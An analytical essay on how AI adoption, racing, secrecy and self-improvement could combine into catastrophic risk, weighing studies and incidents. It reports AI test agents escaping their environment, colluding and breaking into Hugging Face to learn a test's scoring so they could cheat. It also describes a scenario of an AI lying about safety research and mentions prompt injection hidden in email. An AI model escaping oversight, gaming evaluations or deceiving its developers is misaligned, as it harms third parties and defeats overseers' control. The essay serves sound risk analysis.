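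The prediction about risky uses holds up best where someone can block them. British banks answer to regulators, and very few of their AI uses were fully autonomous. Ukraine's drone makers supply an army that is losing drones to jamming, and they automated one of the most dangerous tasks. Software development has no regulator, yet banks, hospitals and power companies use its products, so an agent that edits code can affect a dangerous system that nobody would have allowed it to run.

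Average adoption may also be the wrong measure of the risk of catastrophic harm. Even if four fifths of businesses use no AI, the remaining fifth can include the few whose failure would hurt a great many people. AI companies also already rely on their own models for research.

### How voluntary is it?

Much adoption is voluntary, and some happens without an employer's involvement. Businesses that report using AI employ 32% of workers, yet about 41% of people in the survey that Allen cites used generative AI for work. The surveys cover somewhat different workers, so the gap is only suggestive, but it probably reflects many people using a chatbot at work on their own initiative.

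Other workers have little choice about using AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation, and that teams asking for more people must first show why AI couldn't do the work. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the same year that he had dismissed engineers who had no good reason for missing his deadline to start using AI coding tools. Both companies adopted AI freely, but surveys that measure only whether people use AI at work don't distinguish employees who were required to use it from those who wanted to.

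Competition can limit a company's choice too. Suppose an AI agent costs each of two rival firms $10,000 a year and wins $20,000 of business from a competitor without one. Each firm is better off buying the agent whatever the other does. But if both buy it, no business changes hands and each is $10,000 worse off than if neither had. The example leaves out any gain in productivity, which would often make adoption worthwhile for both. Still, it shows that rapid adoption doesn't prove that firms benefit, since they may be buying AI mainly to avoid falling behind. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

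People affected by an AI system usually have no say in whether it is used. A loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's software, and a patient seldom knows which program ranked the hospital's waiting list. Adoption is voluntary for the person who decides to install the system, but that person may not be the one it harms.

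## How can freely chosen adoption raise catastrophic risk?

Freely chosen adoption can raise catastrophic risk because the people who decide to use an AI system get most of the benefit but bear only a small part of the danger. Economists call the danger to everyone else an externality, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines as a cost or benefit to a third party who isn't directly involved.

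Suppose 1,000 companies each gain $1 million a year from AI, and each adds a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. If a company would itself lose $1 billion in the disaster, using AI adds only $10,000 a year to its own expected losses, so adopting it is a sensible decision for the company. But that decision costs the world an expected $10 million a year. Together, the companies gain $1 billion a year and create an expected loss of $10 billion a year.

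If the disaster were 100 times less likely, the same adoption would leave the world better off. Externalities can also be good, as when AI helps one company invent a drug that others can later copy. So even if each choice benefits the chooser, the total could be safe or dangerous, depending on how adoption could cause harm. The evidence is much better for some mechanisms of harm than for others.

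### One flaw, many failures

Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, about ten fail in a typical year, and it is very rare for more than 25 to fail. If they all rely on one AI model with a 1% chance of a disabling flaw, usually none fail, but there is a 1% chance that all fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

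The average is ten failures a year in both cases, but failing together is worse when organisations depend on one another for help. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to the next hospital only if that hospital's computers still work. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update had nothing to do with generative AI, and most organisations recovered within days, so a huge common-mode failure can fall far short of a catastrophe.

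Buying models from different companies gives less protection against shared errors than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

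Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Competition to build the best model could therefore make the leading models fail in more similar ways. Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of using one AI to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

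Copies of a single model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI forecasters were wrong about the same questions, and found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies. With a correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters that n copies are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a thousand would be worth only about 1.5.

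These correlations are hard to interpret. Two students who have never met may choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that the apparent excess agreement between models can almost vanish, depending on how analysts define independence and which models and questions they include. Shared technology therefore may not explain every shared mistake. But people who rely on several models as backups still face a risk, because the models can fail together when a problem is hard for all of them.

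Shared AI can also make decisions worse even when no system fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, in a random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking of candidates. The paper proves that both firms may choose the algorithm even though both would do better if neither used it.

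Suppose, for example, that there is one outstanding candidate. A recruiter recognises this person 50% of the time and the algorithm 70% of the time, and either one ranks the person last when it gets them wrong. A firm's chance of hiring the candidate is then:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

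The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms use it and end up with 35% instead of 37.5%. A second recruiter may notice someone the first missed, but a second firm using the same algorithm repeats the first firm's mistake.

The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concluded from a related hiring model that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Raghavan has since criticized the wider worry about shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that a shared hiring algorithm doesn't leave more people without work, because the number of jobs stays the same. It may also be easier to check one algorithm for discrimination than dozens. They accept that a variety of algorithms can provide more information, but a single system could combine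 them all, if that proves practical.

Hedden and Raghavan mainly discuss hiring and don't evaluate the objection that systems could fail simultaneously. When a hiring algorithm wrongly rejects one person, somebody else gets the job, but a failure of the software running a power grid has no such offsetting benefit. Their argument is therefore a much stronger answer to claims of unfairness than to concerns about common-mode failure.

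### Losing the skills to work without AI

An organisation can survive an AI failure more easily if its staff still know how to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI can erode such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to highlight possible growths. Experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

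A drop of six percentage points matters to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also performed 1,382 examinations after introducing the tool, up from 795 before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even the examinations done with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too.

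A later experiment avoids some of these problems but measures learning rather than the loss of an existing skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete tasks with or without AI, using a software library they didn't know. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations did better than those who just had the AI write the code, though they may have been more motivated to begin with. The quiz didn't measure how much either group would remember a year later.

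*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey from May in which 39% of American chatbot users said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% said they felt lazy at least some of the time when they used it. But many also said that chatbots had helped them learn, and these self-reports don't show whether users' abilities have declined.

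People have lost many skills without much harm. Few drivers could repair their own engine, but mechanics can do it for them. Losing a skill becomes dangerous when the tool can fail everywhere at once, the work can't wait and relearning takes years. Airlines deal with this by making pilots practise for emergencies that most of them will never face. Other organisations could make staff practise for AI failures, but regular practice costs money and brings no visible benefit until something goes wrong.

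### Delegated authority

An AI agent that can pay invoices, edit software or switch off equipment can do damage before anyone notices a mistake, whereas an AI that only gives advice needs a person to act on its advice. Each permission may be reasonable by itself, but the danger often comes from combining them. For example, if an agent can both read incoming email and make payments, a criminal may be able to steal money by hiding instructions in a message.

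Chin cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex, tightly connected system can combine into a disaster even though each part seems to work as intended. Such combinations become harder to foresee as more organisations connect their AI agents.

People also delegate personal judgement to AI. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an AI classifier to check about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that it might be undermining the user's independence. They found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, for instance because Claude confirmed an unfounded belief that someone was persecuting the user. Claude might distort the user's values in about one conversation in 2,100, and might lead the user to act against their own values in about one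 in 6,000, as when it wrote an intimate message that the user sent unchanged.

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 of the first kind. Users also rated conversations with this potential higher than others, so a company that trains its models to please people could make the problem worse. Ratings were lower when there were signs that users had acted on distorted values or sent messages that weren't really their own, which suggests that some users regretted it.

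The study provides stronger evidence that people willingly hand over judgement than that doing so harms them. Its categories measure the potential for harm, the classifier can misclassify conversations, and a person who asks for firm advice may know what they want. The study is also weak evidence about banks or armies, where other people can review a decision. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper about much larger losses of human control, shares two authors with the study.

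### When is it too late to turn back?

The social scientist David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol, for example, stayed on sale for decades after scientists had shown that lead harms children's brains. Fuel companies began selling it in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. AI can become entrenched much faster. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a newer one, and so many users objected that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Users' attachment to the model delayed its removal from ChatGPT by months, until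 February 2026. Replacing a model that runs a company's payroll or a government's benefits system would be harder.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that speeds up economic growth but may turn out to be dangerous. Some industries can't go back to the old technology once they have switched. In the model, the best policy is usually to adopt the new technology slowly at first, then faster as people become more confident that it is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

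When harm may be irreversible, waiting to learn more can be worth more than adopting immediately. Suppose AI would bring an industry $10 billion a year for ten years, but there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would do $500 billion of permanent damage. Adopting immediately is worth $100 billion in benefits minus an expected loss of $50 billion, or $50 billion. If the industry instead waits a year to find out whether the flaw exists, it loses that year's $10 billion but can avoid adopting a flawed AI. It then has a 90% chance of gaining the remaining $90 billion, which is worth $81 billion.

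If the industry could instead discover the flaw after a year of use and switch the AI off for $5 billion, with no other damage, immediate adoption would be worth $90.5 billion and would be the better choice. The argument for going slowly is therefore much stronger for a tool that controls essential infrastructure than for one that suggests email subject lines.

Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. If the flaw appears only in real use, an industry that waits a year may know no more than it did before. When the technology could have saved lives, people also die because of the delay.

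### Cheaper tools for attackers

When AI is widely available, criminals and hostile states get the same tools as everyone else. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined agent software designed to test an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

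The NCSC also gave reasons not to exaggerate the threat. The attackers had not exploited any new kinds of weakness, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Current tools are also "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, though future ones may not be.

In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compares Epoch AI's polls of American adults from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable change in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

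The two findings are compatible. The NCSC described attacks on organisations in a different country, and individuals would never notice most of those attacks. The increase also began around the time of Epoch's second poll. Epoch's polls are therefore good evidence that cyber incidents hadn't surged for ordinary Americans by September, but poor evidence about attacks on companies and governments that autumn.

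The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 27 published reports of AI-assisted attacks in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack in none of the 2024 cases, 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 cases. But the database includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, so more interest in the subject would also raise the numbers. Anthropic's September report on misuse of Claude (2026) likewise describes attackers who could work faster, on more targets and with fewer resources. All its cases involved the less restricted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against hacking.

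Mass adoption's role in these attacks is less clear. A criminal needs only one copy of an open-weight model and would benefit from it even if nobody else used AI. Adoption contributes indirectly, by creating a market for cheap models and easy-to-use agents. It also gives attackers more targets, because every agent with access to a company's accounts is another possible way in. Most of these attacks have been ordinary crime, but the same methods would pose a catastrophic risk if they worked against many power grids or hospitals at once.

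### Could people lose control without a takeover?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over more of these roles because it is cheaper or better, institutions have less reason to care what people want.

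The process could go roughly like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, because those that don't lose business to those that do.
2. Wages supply a smaller share of taxes and consumer spending, so governments and companies depend less on ordinary people.
3. Companies use their wealth, and AI's skill at persuasion, to influence laws and public opinion.
4. People still have votes and legal rights, but can no longer use them to change the direction of the economy or the state.

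No single step requires a malicious AI or an especially large technical advance. Losing influence in one part of society could also weaken people's influence in others. People would normally turn to the government if the economy stopped serving them, but the government would be less help if it depended on AI companies for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues regard this loss of influence as a possible existential catastrophe because it might be permanent.

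Some states that live on oil revenue give a rough idea of how this could happen. A ruler who doesn't need to tax citizens has less reason to listen to them. But Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. So other things besides dependence on people's work can help keep a government responsive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that AI would keep progressing while people lost their power. The objection is important because AI development needs investors, electricity, chip factories and political stability. Mass unemployment could interrupt that development by causing riots, a collapse in consumer spending or the election of a government that promises to stop automation. An interruption might preserve people's influence, though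 a severe social crisis could also be a catastrophe.

Well-aligned AI would solve the problem only if people could also agree on limits. If everyone had an AI adviser that served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing power and help them organise. But a company's AI would serve the company too, and the company could probably afford a better one.

Gradual disempowerment is an argument about a possible future, and there is still little direct evidence for it. Cheap AI could instead spread power more widely, because it gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by tracking whether governments become less responsive to voters as they depend less on people's work. A fall in employment alone wouldn't show that people had lost power, since retired people don't work and still have a great deal of political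 influence.

### Does wide use make AI safer?

Wide use can reduce risk by exposing faults while they are still small. OpenAI has long defended its policy of "iterative deployment" partly for this reason. Suppose a model makes a serious error once in a million uses. A developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If a million people use the model ten times each, the error will happen about ten times, and somebody will probably report it.

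But most of this benefit comes from the early users. If a billion people used the model ten times each, the same error would happen about 10,000 times, and the developer would learn little more from the repeats. Wider use does help find even rarer faults, as long as society can survive the first failure.

Feedback works best for faults that appear quickly and are easy to see and fix. Users soon notice that a chatbot invents court cases. They may not notice for years that their skills are fading, and ordinary use can't show how a thousand connected agents would behave in a war or a financial panic. Feedback would also be reassuring if a misaligned model behaved well until it had more power. Learning about a fault helps only if someone can correct it everywhere, which is hard with open-weight models.

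The evidence that AI equips defenders is stronger. In June 2026, software makers and researchers disclosed about 1,550 serious flaws, more than three times the highest monthly total before Claude Mythos, according to Epoch AI (2026). AI made flaws easier to find, though part of the increase may reflect more people looking. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws. The NCSC's warning three weeks later was about attacks through familiar weaknesses, so it needn't contradict this.

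Finding a flaw protects nobody until organisations install the fix, and many are slow to do so. Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers with autonomous agents. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, but a defensive agent can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, for example by wrongly shutting down a hospital's network. David Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

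Defenders can sometimes benefit from AI without mass adoption. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began by giving a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before any general release, and Anthropic says the project has found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But small companies and local hospitals, which also need good defensive tools, were mostly outside that group.

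## How do the four factors act on one another?

The four factors can strengthen one another, but they can also set off reactions that weaken them. For example, competition gives companies a reason to keep secrets, while an accident that becomes public can lead to a pause. Some of these links have appeared in real events and others only in models and games. There is no good evidence yet that the links together form a single self-reinforcing loop.

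### What happens if everything doubles?

With its invented starting values, the earlier formula gave a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000. Doubling the number of high-stakes deployments (N), the chance of a dangerous fault in each (f), the chance that safeguards miss it (m) and the chance that a missed fault spreads (s) gives

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

times as much, or 16 in 10,000. Over a century, the risk goes from about 1% to about 15%.

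Multiplying averages like this works only if the terms are independent, and they probably aren't. A company in a hurry may build more faults into its systems and test them less. Suppose half of the deployments come from hurried companies, whose values for f, m and s are each three times those of careful companies. If the averages are the same as before, the true starting risk is 1.75 in 10,000, and hurried companies cause 96% of it. Doubling every term then gives 28 in 10,000, compared with the simple estimate of 16.

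A shared cause can also make an estimate too high. For example, a company might skip a test to launch sooner, so its customers never see a result that would have worried them. An analyst might then count the skipped test twice, doubling m once for competition and again for unequal information. Counting it once would reduce the sixteenfold increase to eightfold.

Overlap matters just as much when people add up separate risks. In the forum post *New paper*, Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. At exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if the catastrophes always happened together.

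There is also no single right way to divide the risk among factors that multiply. Removing any one doubling from the sixteenfold case cuts the risk from 16 to 8 in 10,000, so half of the total could be attributed to each of the four factors. But adding the same doubling to the original case raises the risk only from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

The doublings here are invented, and published multipliers for interactions between AI risks are often not based on data either. To support a claim that racing and secrecy together make AI five times as dangerous, someone would have to measure how often safeguards fail with racing alone, with secrecy alone, with both and with neither.

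### How good is the evidence for each link?

In the table, "documented" means the link has appeared in at least one real case, even a small one. "Plausible" means there are good reasons to expect the link and partial evidence for it, and "speculative" means it rests mainly on arguments or models.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Self-improving AI raises the prize for winning, which adds to the pressure to race | Plausible |
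| Racing gives companies a reason for secrecy | Documented |
| Secrecy lets an acceleration run unseen | Documented |
| Racing shortens development cycles, which speeds up self-improvement | Speculative |
| Adoption brings in revenue that buys computing power | Plausible |
| Dependence makes existing AI products costly to withdraw | Documented |
| Dependence makes it costly to stop developing stronger AI | Speculative |
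| Incidents lead companies to pause | Documented |
| Incidents lead governments to make stricter rules | Plausible |

If AI can speed up its own development, a company or country that is slightly ahead may expect its lead to grow, which makes being first more valuable. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a scenario in which everyone can see that the United States is about to build superintelligence three months before China. China might then consider drastic action, such as attacking American data centres, although the same fear could also push the two countries into a deal. Anthropic has reportedly told investors that its work on self-improving AI is a competitive advantage, so companies do seem to see a benefit in being ahead, but this doesn't show that pursuing it has made any of them less careful.

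The link from competition to secrecy is better supported because a company has stated it. Anthropic said it withheld METR's full assessment from a British parliamentary committee because the assessment could help rivals.

Secrecy has also hidden an acceleration. Anthropic's August report understated it, and outsiders learned this only in November. Nobody knows whether governments would have acted if they had known earlier.

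Even people with all the data might miss the moment when self-improvement takes off. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training, and σ (not the σ used earlier) is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, each improvement raises research productivity by more than enough to offset the added difficulty, so gains compound. But when R is barely above 1, they compound so slowly that the change looks like ordinary progress.

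A company can also make rapid progress by spending more on chips and staff while R stays below 1. Fast-rising benchmark scores therefore aren't enough to show whether AI has begun to amplify itself. To find out, someone would have to estimate a, χ and σ over several generations of models, using data that companies mostly keep private.

Burtsev's model also suggests how racing could speed up self-improvement. However much a company spends, each improvement has to pass through a development cycle before it can help with the next one. If R is 1.2 and the cycle takes six months, the effect of an early improvement takes at least 23 months to double. With a three-month cycle, it could double in about 11 months. A company that cut safety tests to shorten its cycle would therefore have less protection just as its AI began to improve faster.

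Secrecy between companies may slow this process down. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from what the other discovers. Neither company's improvements would amplify themselves alone, but together the two companies have an R of 1.1. In Gan's model, described earlier, publishing every discovery would remove the incentive to race. If both results are right, openness would weaken competition but strengthen self-improvement. The numbers in Burtsev's model are illustrations rather than estimates, so they can't show which effect is larger.

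Adoption should speed up AI research because customers' payments help companies buy computing power. The size of this effect is harder to judge, since investors also supply a lot of money, and a company with good prospects could keep buying chips for a while after its sales slowed. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, extra computing power speeds up progress without changing R.

The spread of AI may also increase the number of competitors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if many groups can get AI systems that can help with AI research, more of them can work at the frontier, and a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange. It also argues that competition makes developers less likely to notice signs of danger. If so, competition could leave a company unaware of its own risks as well as unwilling to share what it knows.

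Users' dependence on GPT-4o has already made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw. But developers can stop training new models without switching off old ones, so ChatGPT kept running through the September pause. Dependence may therefore be a much bigger obstacle to withdrawing existing products than to stopping the race to build stronger ones, unless customers or investors come to rely on constant improvement.

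Competition can sometimes reward caution, because AI companies compete for researchers as well as customers. When OpenAI paused training in August, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause, Axios reported. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other people who worked on safety or ethics. Freedman also said that the length and strength of such pauses would depend partly on market pressure.

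### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident can lead to a pause only if somebody notices it, and OpenAI took weeks to understand its most serious one. In July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents left the test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

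*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given test tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI wasn't using the check they were trying to get around.

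OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test, but on-call staff advise that it doesn't need to stop |
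| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of an internal service. The leaders of the response don't realise how important the agents' communication is |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data |
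| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

In disclosing the attack, OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had accessed some private data and gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports.

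Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI changed its rules. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The company expects staff to pause the work if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

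Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company shared about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and could redact unpublished information from their report, though the investigators said that they had noted any important redaction. OpenAI also limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and a later attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems. Their review did not cover the company's investigation of itself either, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of why the June run continued.

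Wijk and colleagues also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future. This worry influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

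### Did the four factors interact?

Of the four factors, unequal information most clearly contributed. One OpenAI team saw a warning sign seven weeks before the company understood what was happening, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what that team knew. Hugging Face had no way to know that a company was testing an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's own openness probably helped end the confusion, because OpenAI could connect its internal alert with an attack it had already read about.

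Competition may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI let a test continue after a security alert in June, and in July it resumed testing two days after finding a serious break-in. A company might do that because it feared falling behind or because it believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of written reasoning to these tests, and the published record doesn't show whether competition was the reason. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

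AI research automation played only an indirect role, since the agents were taking a hacking test rather than designing their successors. Still, fast research had produced a model whose abilities exceeded its safeguards, and OpenAI later cited rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for tightening those safeguards.

Mass adoption did little to cause the attack, since the model behind most of it had never been on sale. OpenAI's later tests found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. The products that millions of people used therefore had stronger safeguards than the company's internal tests. Adoption did increase the potential harm, because many developers rely on Hugging Face, and an attack that altered the models it hosts could have harmed them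 all.

Open-weight AI also helped with the defence. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to reconstruct the attack from about 17,600 recorded events. The company ran the model on its own computers, so it didn't have to send the stolen passwords and other sensitive records elsewhere.

The attack also shows why it can be wrong to assume that agents act independently. OpenAI had set up the agents as separate test runs, but they pooled their discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Anyone who estimated the danger by multiplying one agent's chance of escape by the number of agents would have badly misjudged it.

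The attack contributed to OpenAI's August pause, but OpenAI was also responding to its early evidence about Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent. A source told Axios that the attack had begun a wider change in how AI companies thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that keeping humans in charge would take more than a temporary pause by one company.

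The case documents two links. Poor information let a danger grow, and the discovery of that danger helped bring about a pause. The case doesn't show all four factors driving one another, and it gives little reason to expect that people will always notice such dangers in time. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

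### What have simulation games found?

Some researchers use games to explore how companies and governments would respond to one another over several years, which a single incident can't show. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players typically form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and what AI research to do, and can keep some of these choices secret. A dice roll usually decides whether the most advanced AI is safe.

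The company teams often stressed safety in public while neglecting it in private. In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the chance to delay their most advanced AI, but no team did so because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew a lot about AI risk. Teams frequently stole one another's research, and in quite a few games the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

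Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one important team usually broke them in secret. But pausing before anyone reached the most advanced kinds of AI often led to better outcomes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought such caution was perhaps less realistic than racing.

In these games, racing led to secrecy, which made agreements harder to trust. But the players had nothing at stake beyond the game, and many came from groups already interested in AI risk. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They completed records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so much of the evidence is their memory of what usually happened.

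Some of the results also came from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead and create new problems unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments usually fell behind is some evidence of how players handled the rules but little evidence of how often real governments would fail. OpenAI was more cautious than the players in at least one respect when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over poor safety results, though it was giving up a product launch rather than victory in a final race.

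### What does *AI 2027* assume?

Scenarios can follow a chain of events in more detail than a game, but their writers choose every event. *AI 2027* includes most of the links discussed above. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises the plot. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds agents that automate AI research, speeding up their own development. The United States and China are racing, and neither can stop without handing victory to the other. OpenBrain's AI then lies about safety research and makes its successors loyal to itself. Researchers discover the deception, the public is outraged, and leaders must choose between slowing down and racing on. Secrecy also matters, because only a small, vetted group knows that the most capable models exist, as a teaching guide to *AI 2027* explains.

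The scenario in *AI 2027* has one ending for each choice. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that its timing is close to what they consider most likely, but the writers' median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035. A story with many steps can be the most likely one and still be improbable. If ten events each have an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about an 11% chance of happening.

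Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* praised the team's forecasting record but said the scenario relied on "very generous assumptions". The reviewer thought it read as if the writers had started from an intelligence explosion and worked backwards to explain it.

The assumption that neither country can stop is especially important, because it means a government that learns of the danger still has a reason to continue. If the two countries could check each other's computing power, or if being second were less disastrous than they feared, learning of the danger could lead them to pause together. Agreement between *AI 2027* and the games adds little support for the assumption, because *AI 2027* drew on wargames.

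## Does faster progress always mean more risk?

Faster progress can lower the total risk of catastrophe if the danger comes mainly from a vulnerable period that better technology would end. Faster progress raises the risk if the danger comes from the change itself and people need time to handle it. AI has both kinds of danger, so the effect of speed depends on which kind is larger and on whether safeguards speed up too.

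### Leaving a dangerous stage sooner

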